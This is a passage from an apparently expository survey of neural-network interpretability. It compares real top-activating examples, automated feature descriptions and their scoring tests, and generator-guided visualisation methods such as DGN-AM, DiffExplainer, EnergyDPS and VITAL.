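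A unit's precision was the share of images that fit its theme. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. In the scene network's last pooling layer, many units responded to objects, although the network was trained only on scene labels. Of the layer's 256 units, 15 responded to buildings, 6 responded to different types of lamp, and 115 did not detect objects. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54).

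Precision measures how many of the top images show lamps, but not how many lamps the unit misses. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) describes a supposed butterfly detector that had zero activation on 5.8% of monarch butterfly photographs.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the workers with a dataset called Broden, in which people had already labelled objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. Their method treats each unit as an attempt to outline a concept:

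1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region $M$ above the threshold.
3. Compare $M$ with the labelled region $L_c$ for every concept $c$.
4. Give the unit the name of the concept that matches best.

The measure of agreement is the intersection over union, added up over the images:

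$$\text{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04. The fixed size of $M$ limits how high the score can go, so this threshold is less lenient than it seems. If $M$ covers 0.5% of the total area and the concept covers 5%, the score cannot exceed 0.10, even if every marked pixel lies on the concept.

The team used the method to test whether single units are easier to interpret than other directions in a layer. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation lost no information, since a network that undid it would classify images exactly as before. But the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. So in this layer, at least, training had aligned many recognisable concepts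 with individual units.

The list of concepts limits how good the names can be. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the method's names for units that people could interpret, compared with 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37%, compared with 82% for people, because Broden had few suitable names for simple patterns. The method also sometimes described a unit differently from people, such as "crosswalk" for a unit they had labelled "horizontal lines".

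*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the regions overlap only weakly, that about three quarters of the concepts match no unit, and that a match does not show what role the unit plays in the network. The limit on the score partly explains the weak overlap. The last objection is more serious, because a unit could respond to trees without the rest of the network using that response. Bau and colleagues had already addressed this in 2020 by switching units off, as in the ski resort experiment in the first section. They also replaced the hand-made labels with a model that outlines 1,825 concepts automatically, so they could use unlabelled images.

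### How many examples, and which part of each

Erhan and colleagues had decided against using real examples because they didn't know how many to keep, how to combine them, or which part of each one mattered. Later researchers found workable answers to all three questions.

There is still no standard number of top examples to inspect. One is too few, since even the best of a million inputs can consist almost entirely of detail irrelevant to the unit. A larger set also makes misleading coincidences less likely. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and 90% of the photographs with grass also contain an animal. If the top examples are otherwise typical of photographs with grass, the top nine will all contain an animal 39% of the time, but the top 60 will all contain one only 0.2% of the time.

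In most studies, a person combines the examples by looking for what they share. Averaging the pixels worked for the linear unit in the last section, but it would produce a blur if the pattern appeared in different positions. If a unit has several facets, one can first sort its examples into clusters. *Feature Visualization* describes work by Wei and colleagues, who clustered a network's activations over its training set to separate the different appearances of a class. According to the article, grouping real data this way may separate footballs from golf balls more naturally than an optimisation that only pushes synthetic images to differ.

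To find the part that matters, Achtibat and colleagues developed Concept Relevance Propagation. It builds on an older method that starts with the score of an output, such as "dog", and distributes it backwards through the network as "relevance". If unit $j$ has relevance $R_j$, and unit $i$ in the layer below contributed $z_{ij}$ to its total $z_j$, then unit $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

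Suppose a unit has a relevance of 8 and a total of 4, made up of contributions of 3, 2 and −1 from three units below it. Those units receive relevances of 6, 4 and −2, which add up to 8. Repeating this step down to the pixels gives a map of what supported the output, but the map mixes the effects of all the hidden units. Concept Relevance Propagation therefore sets the relevance of all but one channel in the chosen layer to zero before continuing. The resulting map shows where that channel's contribution came from, and the program can use it to black out the rest of each example.

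Achtibat and colleagues also rank the examples by relevance instead of activation. In a version of VGG-16, several channels reacted to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The examples that activated these channels most strongly suggested that the channels detected white strokes. The examples with the highest relevance showed written characters, and the team found similar watermarks in other classes, including "whistle" and "can opener". One of the channels also helped the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spiders' webs by their threads.

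The team regards the relevance-based examples as more faithful because a strong activation doesn't always affect the output, but the two rankings measure different things. "White strokes" is a reasonable summary of what activates the channel, since it covers letters, whiskers and webs. The relevance ranking shows which of these the network uses for a given class. This ranking also changes with the class, so it gives a hidden unit several sets of examples instead of one.

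Even well-cropped examples do not show what would fail to activate the unit, so one also needs contrast examples with weak or no activation. If a unit is strongly active on a brown dog and inactive on a brown sofa, colour alone cannot explain its response. Contrast examples appear further down the same ranking, whereas optimisation usually produces only extreme cases. *Feature Visualization* describes a unit whose first synthetic image suggested the tops of dogs' heads. More varied synthetic images suggested fur, and the real examples, which included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to fur, broadly confirmed this.

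### Why language models are usually studied through real text

Gradient ascent can change an image by making its pixels slightly brighter or darker, but words can't be changed by small amounts. A language model converts each token into a vector, and gradient ascent can adjust that vector, but the result generally lies between the vectors of actual tokens and doesn't correspond to any text. Trying every sequence is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens.

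*ContextBench* (2025) reports that early attempts to get around this problem with continuous approximations to the choice of token had partial success on smaller models. A later method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses gradients to choose promising token replacements and then tests them. It can find sequences that activate a chosen neuron strongly, but it doesn't favour readable text. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) extended it to search for prompts that are both highly activating and fluent, with fluency as the data prior. They argue for the method mainly because it can explore how a unit reacts to prompts slightly outside the usual data, which ranking existing text can't do.

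Ranking avoids the difficulty because every candidate is already a piece of text. It also needs only one pass through the text to find examples for all the units the researcher records, whereas optimisation requires a separate search for each one. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which can have millions of features.

### From examples to a written description

Nobody can read through examples for millions of features, so researchers use a second model to summarise them. Automatic naming came from vision research, where Network Dissection was limited to names from a fixed list. MILAN instead used a model trained on captions written by people to describe the images that activate a unit most.

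*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids the need for such captions by using CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image. The method computes how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each image in an unlabelled set, then finds the word whose matches best fit the unit's activations, giving most weight to the images that activate the unit strongly. In a test on the output units of a scene classifier, whose correct names are known, it was right for 58% of the units, compared with 44% for Network Dissection using the same images and list of concepts. For 500 randomly chosen neurons, evaluators judged 65.5% of its descriptions a good match.

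For language models, the standard approach began with OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out a version for autoencoder features:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
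2. Select the 20 fragments with the highest activations.
3. Give five of them to GPT-4, together with the activations, and ask what the feature responds to.
4. Give the description to another model, which predicts the activations on five more of the top fragments and five random ones.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Paulo and colleagues gave the describing model 40 examples per feature, with the active tokens marked, at an estimated cost of $200 per million features. They found that descriptions based only on the top-activating examples were precise but too narrow, while examples from the whole range of activations could make a description too vague. Recent studies often combine both kinds of examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range. *Building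 Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes documents on which the feature is inactive, and limits the description to 20 words.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) places the describing model in a loop that proposes, tests and refines a description, which makes the model less dependent on the first set of examples.

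### Scoring a description

A fluent description can be wrong, so researchers usually test whether it allows a model to predict the feature's behaviour on new examples. They use several kinds of test:

| Test | What the scoring model receives | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The description and a passage | How well the model predicts the activation on each token |
| Detection | The description and several passages | How well it picks out the passages that activate the feature |
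| Fuzzing | The description and passages with some tokens marked | How well it tells correct marks from incorrect ones |
| Generation | Only the description | How strongly new sentences written by the model activate the feature |
| Intervention | Text that the language model wrote while a researcher changed the feature's activation | How much more plausible the text makes the description |

*SAEExplainer* (2026) uses generation, asking for varied sentences of 15 to 30 words. This test can expose a description that is too broad, because many of the sentences won't activate the feature. For detection, random inactive passages are easy to rule out, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds harder ones that activate a different feature with a similar direction.

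Intervention is the only test in the table that measures the feature's effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that causes a model to write words associated with reputation. The passages that activate it follow no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.6, barely above chance. Top-activating examples are a poor guide to such a feature, although its effect on the output is easy to describe.

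Paulo and colleagues also compared the automatic scores with people's ratings of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores correlated most strongly with the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Fuzzing and detection each cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

More recently, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cast doubt on fuzzing in particular by examining fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. The site crops most activating examples so that the strongest token is in the middle. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, while language models given the descriptions reached 83.8%. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct some of them. When Chen placed the marks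 on inactive examples at random, the rule's accuracy fell to 88.0%, compared with 83.8% for the models.

This means that a high score on these tests is weak evidence for a description. It does not show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it disagreed with the correct answer. Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score possible without the description. Chen also built simulation passages that begin at random positions. On these, one scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones, so the descriptions did contain useful information.

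The scores also depend heavily on details that have nothing to do with the feature. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text collection, the random sample of examples, the describing model and the wording of the description. In the language model Pythia-160M, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable test overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the team only reworded the descriptions, so its good agreement with people in the earlier study may not hold in other settings.

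Even a stable score would not show whether the feature matters to the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well as those for trained models. A feature of a random network can still respond to a pattern in the text, such as a particular word, so a description can correctly predict when it activates. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL had high error rates, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts the descriptions named.

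### Causes and coincidences

An advantage of real examples over synthetic images is that each one is readable and could occur in practice, with no objects or other features added by a regulariser or a generative model. The prior affects only which examples are available, so the results still depend on the dataset.

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation is often better than real examples for learning what a unit responds to, because it separates the causes of an activation from things that merely occur with them. If aeroplanes in the dataset almost always appear against the sky, the top examples for an aeroplane unit and for a sky unit may look alike. Looking at more examples helps only if some show one without the other. If 99% of the photographs that show one also show the other, even a set of 60 will all contain both about 55% of the time. An optimised image for the aeroplane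 unit need not include sky unless the sky itself raises the activation. The article places real examples at one end of a range of priors, where the inputs are most realistic and the risk of misleading correlations is greatest.

The same problem occurs with text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that responds to technical and geometric words. These words are common in passages of reasoning, so the feature's top examples include a model working through an equation and planning an answer about online courses. From those examples, it looks like a feature for reasoning, but it is equally active on a plain description of a sculpture made of a cube and a rectangle.

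So the objection applies mainly to rankings used alone. Covering part of an image or writing a new sentence can separate two things that always occur together in the dataset, and these inputs stay close to real ones. But the sentence about the sculpture was useful only because someone had thought to test vocabulary separately from reasoning, whereas an optimised input can sometimes reveal a coincidence that nobody suspected.

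## Searching with a generative model of the data

Real examples are easy to understand, but they show only what a dataset contains. Optimisation over all possible images can go further, but it mostly finds noise. Searching only the images that a generative model can produce is a compromise, because these images are new but resemble the model's training data.

### Optimising the code of an image generator

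Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Let $G(z)$ be the image it produces from the code $z$. Their method, DGN-AM, optimises the code instead of the pixels:

$$z^* = \underset{z}{\arg\max}\; \left[s(G(z)) - \lambda\|z\|\right]$$

The picture for the unit is then $G(z^*)$. The weights of both networks stay fixed. Back-propagation carries the gradient from the unit to the image, and on through the generator to the code:

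$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z} = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

The matrix $\partial G/\partial z$ describes how each pixel changes with each entry of the code. If no small change to the code produces a certain noise pattern, the search can't add that pattern to the image, no matter how much it would raise the activation.

Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to rebuild photographs from the activations of one layer of CaffeNet. They trained it to match the original photograph and that photograph's activations in CaffeNet, and to fool a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Because a code is a set of activations, its normal values can be measured on real photographs. Nguyen and colleagues kept each entry of the code between zero and three times its standard deviation on real photographs,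 which improved the pictures a lot.

The choice of layer also affected the images. Codes for convolutional layers produced fragments repeated across the image, whereas codes for the first fully connected layer, where every unit takes input from the whole image, produced single, coherent objects. The team suggests that each entry of a convolutional code controls only a small area, so the search has to fill in each area without information about the whole image, such as whether it should contain one robin or four. The classifier was CaffeNet in every case, so the search itself must cause at least some of the repetition in pictures like the scattered bell peppers.

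DGN-AM also works on hidden units. On CaffeNet, its images were often consistent with those from an earlier method that used hand-made regularisers. Their colours and textures were more realistic, but the faces of people and animals were poorly rendered. On a network that classifies scenes, the images fitted the labels that online workers had given the units in the study by Zhou, Khosla and colleagues. For a unit that responds to television screens, the images also showed people on television.

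The pictures got worse as the network under study became less like CaffeNet, with GoogLeNet's worse than CaffeNet's and the 50-layer ResNet's worse still. This might be because the generator was built around CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. The team picked the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its picture was.

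When the team synthesised 160-frame videos for a network that recognises human actions, the frames did not follow each other smoothly. This led the team to shuffle the frames of a real video. The network's classification hardly changed, so it was ignoring the order of events.

### Plug and Play Generative Networks

DGN-AM tends to produce the same picture from different random starts. For the "cardoon" unit, every start led to a close-up of the plant against a green background. The nine training photographs that most activate the unit look much the same, but cardoon photographs in general are far more varied.

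In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the search for one best image with a random walk through many good ones. Each step changes the current image $x$ by $\Delta x$, the sum of three terms:

$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log p(x) \;+\; \epsilon_2\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \epsilon_3\, n$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the image more realistic, and the $\epsilon_2$ term makes the classifier more confident in the label $y$. For a hidden unit, the gradient of its activation replaces the classifier's gradient. The last term adds fresh random noise, which keeps the walk from settling on one image. Plain activation maximisation gives the three terms weights of 0, 1 and 0, and adding a norm penalty changes the weights to $\lambda$, 1 and 0.

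If the steps and the noise are in the right proportion, such a walk visits images with about the frequencies given by $p(x \mid y)$. Nguyen and colleagues did not keep to that proportion. One version used the weights 0.00001, 1 and 0.00001, so its images are not exact samples from that distribution.

The $\epsilon_1$ term needs the gradient of $\log p(x)$, although nobody has a formula for $p(x)$. A denoising autoencoder can supply an estimate. It is a network $R$ that learns to remove Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ from images, and

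$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

Removing noise makes an image more likely, so the autoencoder changes its input in the direction of higher probability. As a check, suppose the data are single numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The true gradient is $-x$. With noise of variance 0.01, the best possible denoiser shrinks its input to $x/1.01$, and the formula gives about $-0.99x$. The estimate becomes exact as the noise shrinks to zero, if the autoencoder is large enough and has trained for long enough.

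This worked poorly on pixels. The autoencoder was a poor model of photographs, and the walk moved slowly. The team then applied the same idea to the codes of a DGN-AM generator. The walk moved faster, but the images were about as good and as varied as DGN-AM's.

The big improvement came from making the denoiser pass through an image. The generator turns the code into an image, and a classifier's layers turn the image back into a code. The images of cardoons showed much of the variety of random cardoon photographs. However, the version that produced the best images was trained without the noise, so the theory behind the formula doesn't strictly apply to it.

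### Searching through text prompts

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, object that DGN-AM can show only what its generator learned from its own training images, so it may miss unexpected biases. They use a text-to-image diffusion model instead, which turns random noise into an image step by step while following a prompt. Their method, DiffExplainer, optimises the prompt $t$:

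$$t^* = \underset{t}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[s(G(z, t))\right]$$

Here $z$ is the noise from which the diffusion model starts. The program draws new noise each time it updates the prompt, because a prompt optimised for one noise pattern doesn't work well with others. The gradient has to pass through the whole generation process, which can take hundreds of steps, so the team uses a faster type of diffusion model that needs fewer than ten.

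The prompt is "soft", meaning it consists of vectors that need not match any words. This is a serious problem when searching over inputs to a language model, but here people look at the images, not the prompt. The user can also fix part of the prompt, for example by starting it with "the shape of" to direct the search towards shapes.

Pennisi and colleagues used DiffExplainer to look for features that a classifier should not rely on. For the class "padlock", it produced patterns of wood without any padlock. To find such cases automatically, they generated images for the five most important features of each class, maximising the class score together with the feature's activation, and measured how much of each image the object covered. The images therefore show how a feature supports a class, and may leave out other inputs that activate it.

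*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for prompts made of real words. The language model BERT fills in the blanks in a sentence, and the words it picks go to the image generator Stable Diffusion. The method optimises a few vectors placed in front of the sentence, which influence the words BERT picks. The gradient that reaches these vectors is very weak, so the method also stores the words that have worked best so far and trains BERT's output towards them. Without this step, about 12 in 100 images activated the intended class, compared with 75 in 100 with it.

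The figure of 75 is an average over 30 ImageNet classes. Prompting with only the class name gave 65, so the search added about ten images in a hundred. The gain was larger for the 15 classes whose main features were incidental to the object, where the figure rose from 43 to 63. For "dog sled", none of the five most important features involved a sled.

Carnemolla and colleagues also asked 100 online workers to compare pictures from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with maps of where the classifier's features respond in real photographs. The workers more often saw a match in meaning or context for DEXTER's pictures, and in shape, texture or colour for DiffExplainer's. This fits the difference between their prompts, since words describe objects and settings more easily than exact textures.

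The limits of prompts matter more for hidden units, because a unit may respond to something that is hard to put into words. Zhou and colleagues express this with the KL divergence. Let $p$ be the diffusion model's distribution without a prompt, and $q_\beta$ the tilted distribution, which favours images with higher activations, at an average activation of $m$. For any distribution $q$ that reaches at least this average,

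$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) - \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta \,\|\, p) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, q_\beta)$$

The left-hand side is how much further $q$ is from ordinary images than is necessary to reach the required activation. If no prompt produces a distribution close to $q_\beta$, every prompt that reaches that activation produces a distribution further from ordinary images than necessary.

### EnergyDPS

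Zhou and colleagues therefore leave out the prompt and use the unit to guide the diffusion model directly. Neuroscientists had already used a similar method for regions of the brain. *Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) describes BrainDiVE, which guides a diffusion model towards images that should strongly activate a chosen region of the visual cortex. It does this using a second model that predicts brain activity from images. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) tests this method with a newer prediction model. For each group of regions, the team generated 200 images and kept the five with the highest predicted activity. The content of these images matched the preferences that earlier studies had found for each group.

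Diffusion models suit this purpose because they are denoisers trained at many levels of noise, so they can supply the gradient of the log-probability at each level. At level $i$, the noisy image is

$$x_i = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_i}\;\varepsilon$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_i$ falls from 1 for a clean image to nearly 0 for pure noise. Zhou and colleagues' method, EnergyDPS, works as follows:

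1. Start from pure noise, $x_N$.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate the gradient $u_i$ of the log-probability of $x_i$.
3. Use $u_i$ to estimate the clean image: $\hat{x}_0 = \left(x_i + (1-\bar\alpha_i)\,u_i\right)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}$.
4. Take an ordinary denoising step, which moves the image towards $\hat{x}_0$ and adds a little fresh noise.
5. Add $\zeta_i\,\beta\,\partial s(\hat{x}_0)/\partial x_i$, where $\zeta_i$ is a step size and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance.
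6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 at the next lower noise level until the image is clean.

This method combines the same three influences as Plug and Play Generative Networks. The denoising step makes the image more realistic and adds noise, and the added gradient raises the activation. The program measures the activation on the estimated clean image because a unit's response to a very noisy image would be weak evidence of its response to photographs.

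EnergyDPS samples only approximately from the tilted distribution. A noisy image could have come from many clean ones, and an exact method would average $e^{\beta s}$ over all of them. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of a single estimate, which is close to the average of those clean images and therefore blurred at high noise levels. Computing the exact correction would require training another model for every unit and every value of $\beta$, which is impractical for thousands of features. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues also switched off the guidance whenever the activation exceeded a set limit.

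### The case against hard cut-offs

Zhou and colleagues prefer the tilted distribution to a hard cut-off, which keeps only the inputs above a chosen activation. Since high activations are rare, most inputs above a high cut-off are only just above it. For a unit whose activations follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, about two thirds of the inputs above 4 lie between 4 and 4.25. A small change in the cut-off can replace many examples and change what the unit seems to detect.

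The tilted distribution changes more gradually than the cut-off distribution as the required average activation rises. In a toy example with two-dimensional data, Zhou and colleagues found that raising this average from 7 to 7.08 moved 3.5% of the probability under the cut-off and 1.9% under the tilt.

The argument applies less directly to how researchers usually choose real examples, because they look at the inputs that activate the unit most, not at random inputs above a cut-off. But the top-ranked examples can mislead in another way. When Zhou and colleagues generated images for one feature at increasing activations, the weaker images showed green surfaces and lines, like a tennis court, often with no clear ball. The strongest images consistently showed a tennis ball, but in varied surroundings, so someone who saw only those images would probably miss the court.

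### Results on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, an image network trained without labels. They trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder on one of its middle layers and randomly chose 100 features from those with high activations. They compared EnergyDPS with DiffExplainer and with MACO, which optimises an image while keeping the strengths of its spatial frequencies typical of natural images. They tuned all three methods to reach activations similar to those of each feature's top four photographs. The average activations were 16.2 for EnergyDPS, 15.3 for DiffExplainer and 16.5 for MACO.

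Four people and two AI models then looked at four images per feature and method, without knowing which method had produced them. They described what the images had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4.

| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
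| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

Zhou and colleagues report mean human scores of 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, but these averages include only the first three people. With all four, the means are 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, so EnergyDPS is still well ahead but MACO is above DiffExplainer. All six raters preferred EnergyDPS, but its lead over MACO varied, from 0.13 points for the first person to 2.55 for the third.

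The raters did not see real examples, so the study can't show whether EnergyDPS is better than looking at the top-activating photographs. They also judged only whether the images shared a clear theme, which could still be the wrong one.

Despite its low scores, DiffExplainer activated the features nearly as strongly as the other methods did, but its images often showed something different from the top photographs. This fits the argument about prompts, although Zhou and colleagues used only five soft tokens and longer prompts might do better. For DEXTER, they show one feature, on which its best image reached an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for the other methods.

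EnergyDPS worked less well on ordinary neurons than on autoencoder features. GPT-5.4 gave its images an average score of 2.24 for 100 random neurons and 2.90 for autoencoder features. EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per image, twice as long as MACO but less than half as long as DiffExplainer. Zhou and colleagues list 4,252 seconds for finding real examples, but this counts a full pass over ImageNet for a single feature. One pass can find examples for all the features.

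### VITAL

A search can also use real images as a guide without a generator. *VITAL* starts from a set of reference images. For a hidden unit, these are the 50 patches, cropped from the training photographs, that activate the unit most, with no two from the same photograph. The method then optimises a new image so that its activations in the network's earlier layers have the same distribution as those of the patches.

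To compare two distributions, the program sorts each channel's activations and compares the values at equal ranks. Suppose a channel detects eyes, and its activations at four positions are 8, 0, 0 and 1 for a reference patch. A synthetic image that repeats the eye might give 9, 8, 0 and 9. Sorted, the two lists are 0, 0, 1, 8 and 0, 8, 9, 9, with squared differences of 0, 64, 64 and 1. The two extra eyes account for almost all of the penalty. An image with one eye in a different place has no penalty, because sorting ignores positions.

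The patches may also share features irrelevant to the unit. If a unit responds to birds' beaks and most of the birds stand on grass, matching the distributions would also reproduce the grass. The program therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, which it computes by working backwards through the network, as in Concept Relevance Propagation. The grass activates some channels strongly, but those channels contribute little to the unit's activation, so they have little influence on the image.

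Strictly speaking, this is no longer activation maximisation, because the objective doesn't maximise activation. The result is closer to a composite of the top-activating patches, and it can't show anything that those patches don't contain.

*VITAL* tested its method on 90 hidden units of ResNet-50, comparing the synthetic images with the 50 real images that activate each unit most. One score, the AUC, is the chance that a synthetic image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen one of these real images does. It was 0.56 for VITAL, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.26 for MACO. The ranking is surprising because the Fourier method and MACO explicitly maximise the activation and VITAL does not. Zhou and colleagues got MACO to match the top photographs on DINOv3, so its low score here may depend on the network or the settings.

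In the user study, 58 people rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture of a hidden unit matched the real patches that activate the unit most. VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as MACO. But this test favours VITAL, because VITAL optimises its pictures to resemble patches of this kind.

A second study, which avoids this problem, tested whether the pictures helped 42 people predict how changes to a photograph, such as covering part of it, affect a unit. On nine hidden units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the Fourier method, so VITAL still came first but by a much smaller margin.

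VITAL has other weaknesses. The team acknowledges that many of the method's pictures of hidden units received low ratings and that it handles complicated scenes badly. It also needs two to three minutes per hidden unit. But it can separate the meanings of a polysemantic unit by sorting the reference patches into groups and making a picture for each. For one channel of ResNet-50, this gave separate pictures of a burrito and a dog's body, which MACO had combined in a single image.

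### Units inside a diffusion model

Szokalski and Modrzejewski used optimisation to study the hidden units of a generator itself, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The model runs the same network at 1,000 levels of noise, so a unit may do different things at different levels. They recorded how often each unit was among the 20 most active at each level, chose up to three peaks, and made a picture for each. As an optional step, they added noise matching that level before measuring the activation, which improved some pictures and made others worse.

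For one autoencoder feature, the search produced clear human figures at two of three peaks. At the third, the picture looked like the starting image, and the activation was only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at the best peak. A low activation can therefore suggest that the picture comes mostly from the starting image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also found that a house-like shape, which had seemed meaningful for one channel, appeared for unrelated channels whose searches had started from the same random noise.

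### What comes from the unit and what from the generator

That house is a simple case of a general objection. *VITAL* argues that when a generator makes the picture, it is unclear which parts are due to the network under study and which to the generator. For example, DGN-AM's coherent objects could mean that CaffeNet represents how whole objects look, or that the generator can hardly produce anything else.

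Nguyen and colleagues tested this in their 2016 paper. They trained three networks with the same design as CaffeNet, each on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of those classes. For the first network, they cut each copied photograph into quarters and rearranged them at random. For the second, they swapped the colour channels, and for the third, they blurred the photographs. They then visualised the output units of all three networks with the original generator. The pictures for ordinary classes often had a coherent layout, realistic colours and sharp details. The pictures for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out details.

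The generator was trained only on normal photographs, so these oddities must have come from the networks. This is good evidence that layout, colour and sharpness in DGN-AM's pictures can reflect what a unit has learned. But the networks had to distinguish each altered class from its unaltered version, so training strongly favoured units that responded to the alteration. The experiment doesn't show what happens to properties that don't affect a unit's response. The picture for a unit that responds only to shape would probably still have natural colours, and those would come from the generator.

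Nguyen and colleagues also tested why some pictures lacked a clear object, such as patches of fur for a breed of dog. They took five classes with this problem and moved the photographs that showed the object in a standard view into new classes. After retraining, the pictures for the new classes' units showed whole objects, such as a school bus with wheels and windows. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs showed this view, compared with 49% for brambling, a bird that DGN-AM draws well. The generator could therefore draw whole buses, and the earlier pictures reflected the varied photographs the unit had learned from.

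To check whether BERT or Stable Diffusion was biasing DEXTER's results, Carnemolla and colleagues started the search with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The search still found features of the right class, which shows that the starting words do not decide the outcome. But every run used both models, so the test can't detect a bias that affects all runs.

Zhou and colleagues repeated their DINOv3 experiment with a different generator, a diffusion model trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces. One automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another hardly changed. They conclude that the prior affects the results and that one should interpret the pictures relative to it. However, both scores measure how good an image looks. It would be more useful to have people describe the same features from both sets of images and compare the descriptions.

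In another, more revealing experiment, they guided the diffusion model with both a feature's activation and a written description of a great white shark. As they increased the weight of the description, the images changed completely, but the activation stayed between about 16 and 18. They use this to argue that an added objective can dominate the image, but it also shows that very different images can activate a feature about equally strongly. Without the description, the diffusion model's prior helps determine which of these images appears.

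Part of the problem would remain even with a perfect model of the data. Let $a$ be the part of an image that affects the unit and $b$ everything else. The tilted distribution is then

$$q_\beta(a, b) \;\propto\; p(a)\,e^{\beta s(a)}\;p(b \mid a)$$

The guidance changes how often each $a$ occurs, but the distribution of $b$ given $a$ remains exactly as in the data. If 99% of the aeroplanes in ordinary photographs have sky behind them, so will 99% of the aeroplanes in the samples, even if sky has no effect on the unit. Generators therefore bring back the coincidences that optimisation was supposed to remove. Nguyen and colleagues had argued that grass in a synthetic picture for "lawn mower" is evidence that the unit responds to grass. This evidence is weaker when the generator was trained on photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass.

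VITAL's relevance weights address this problem directly, but its reference images raise a similar question. Adding 20 images of other classes to the references for an output class reduced the share of pictures that a separate classifier recognised from 67% to 47%. ResNet-50, the network under study, still assigned 99.9% of the pictures to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal the change.

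Editing a generated picture can often show whether a detail in it activates the unit or came from the generator. If replacing the sky behind an aeroplane with a plain wall leaves the unit's activation unchanged, the sky came from the generator.

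## Tests of whether people understand units from real or synthetic inputs

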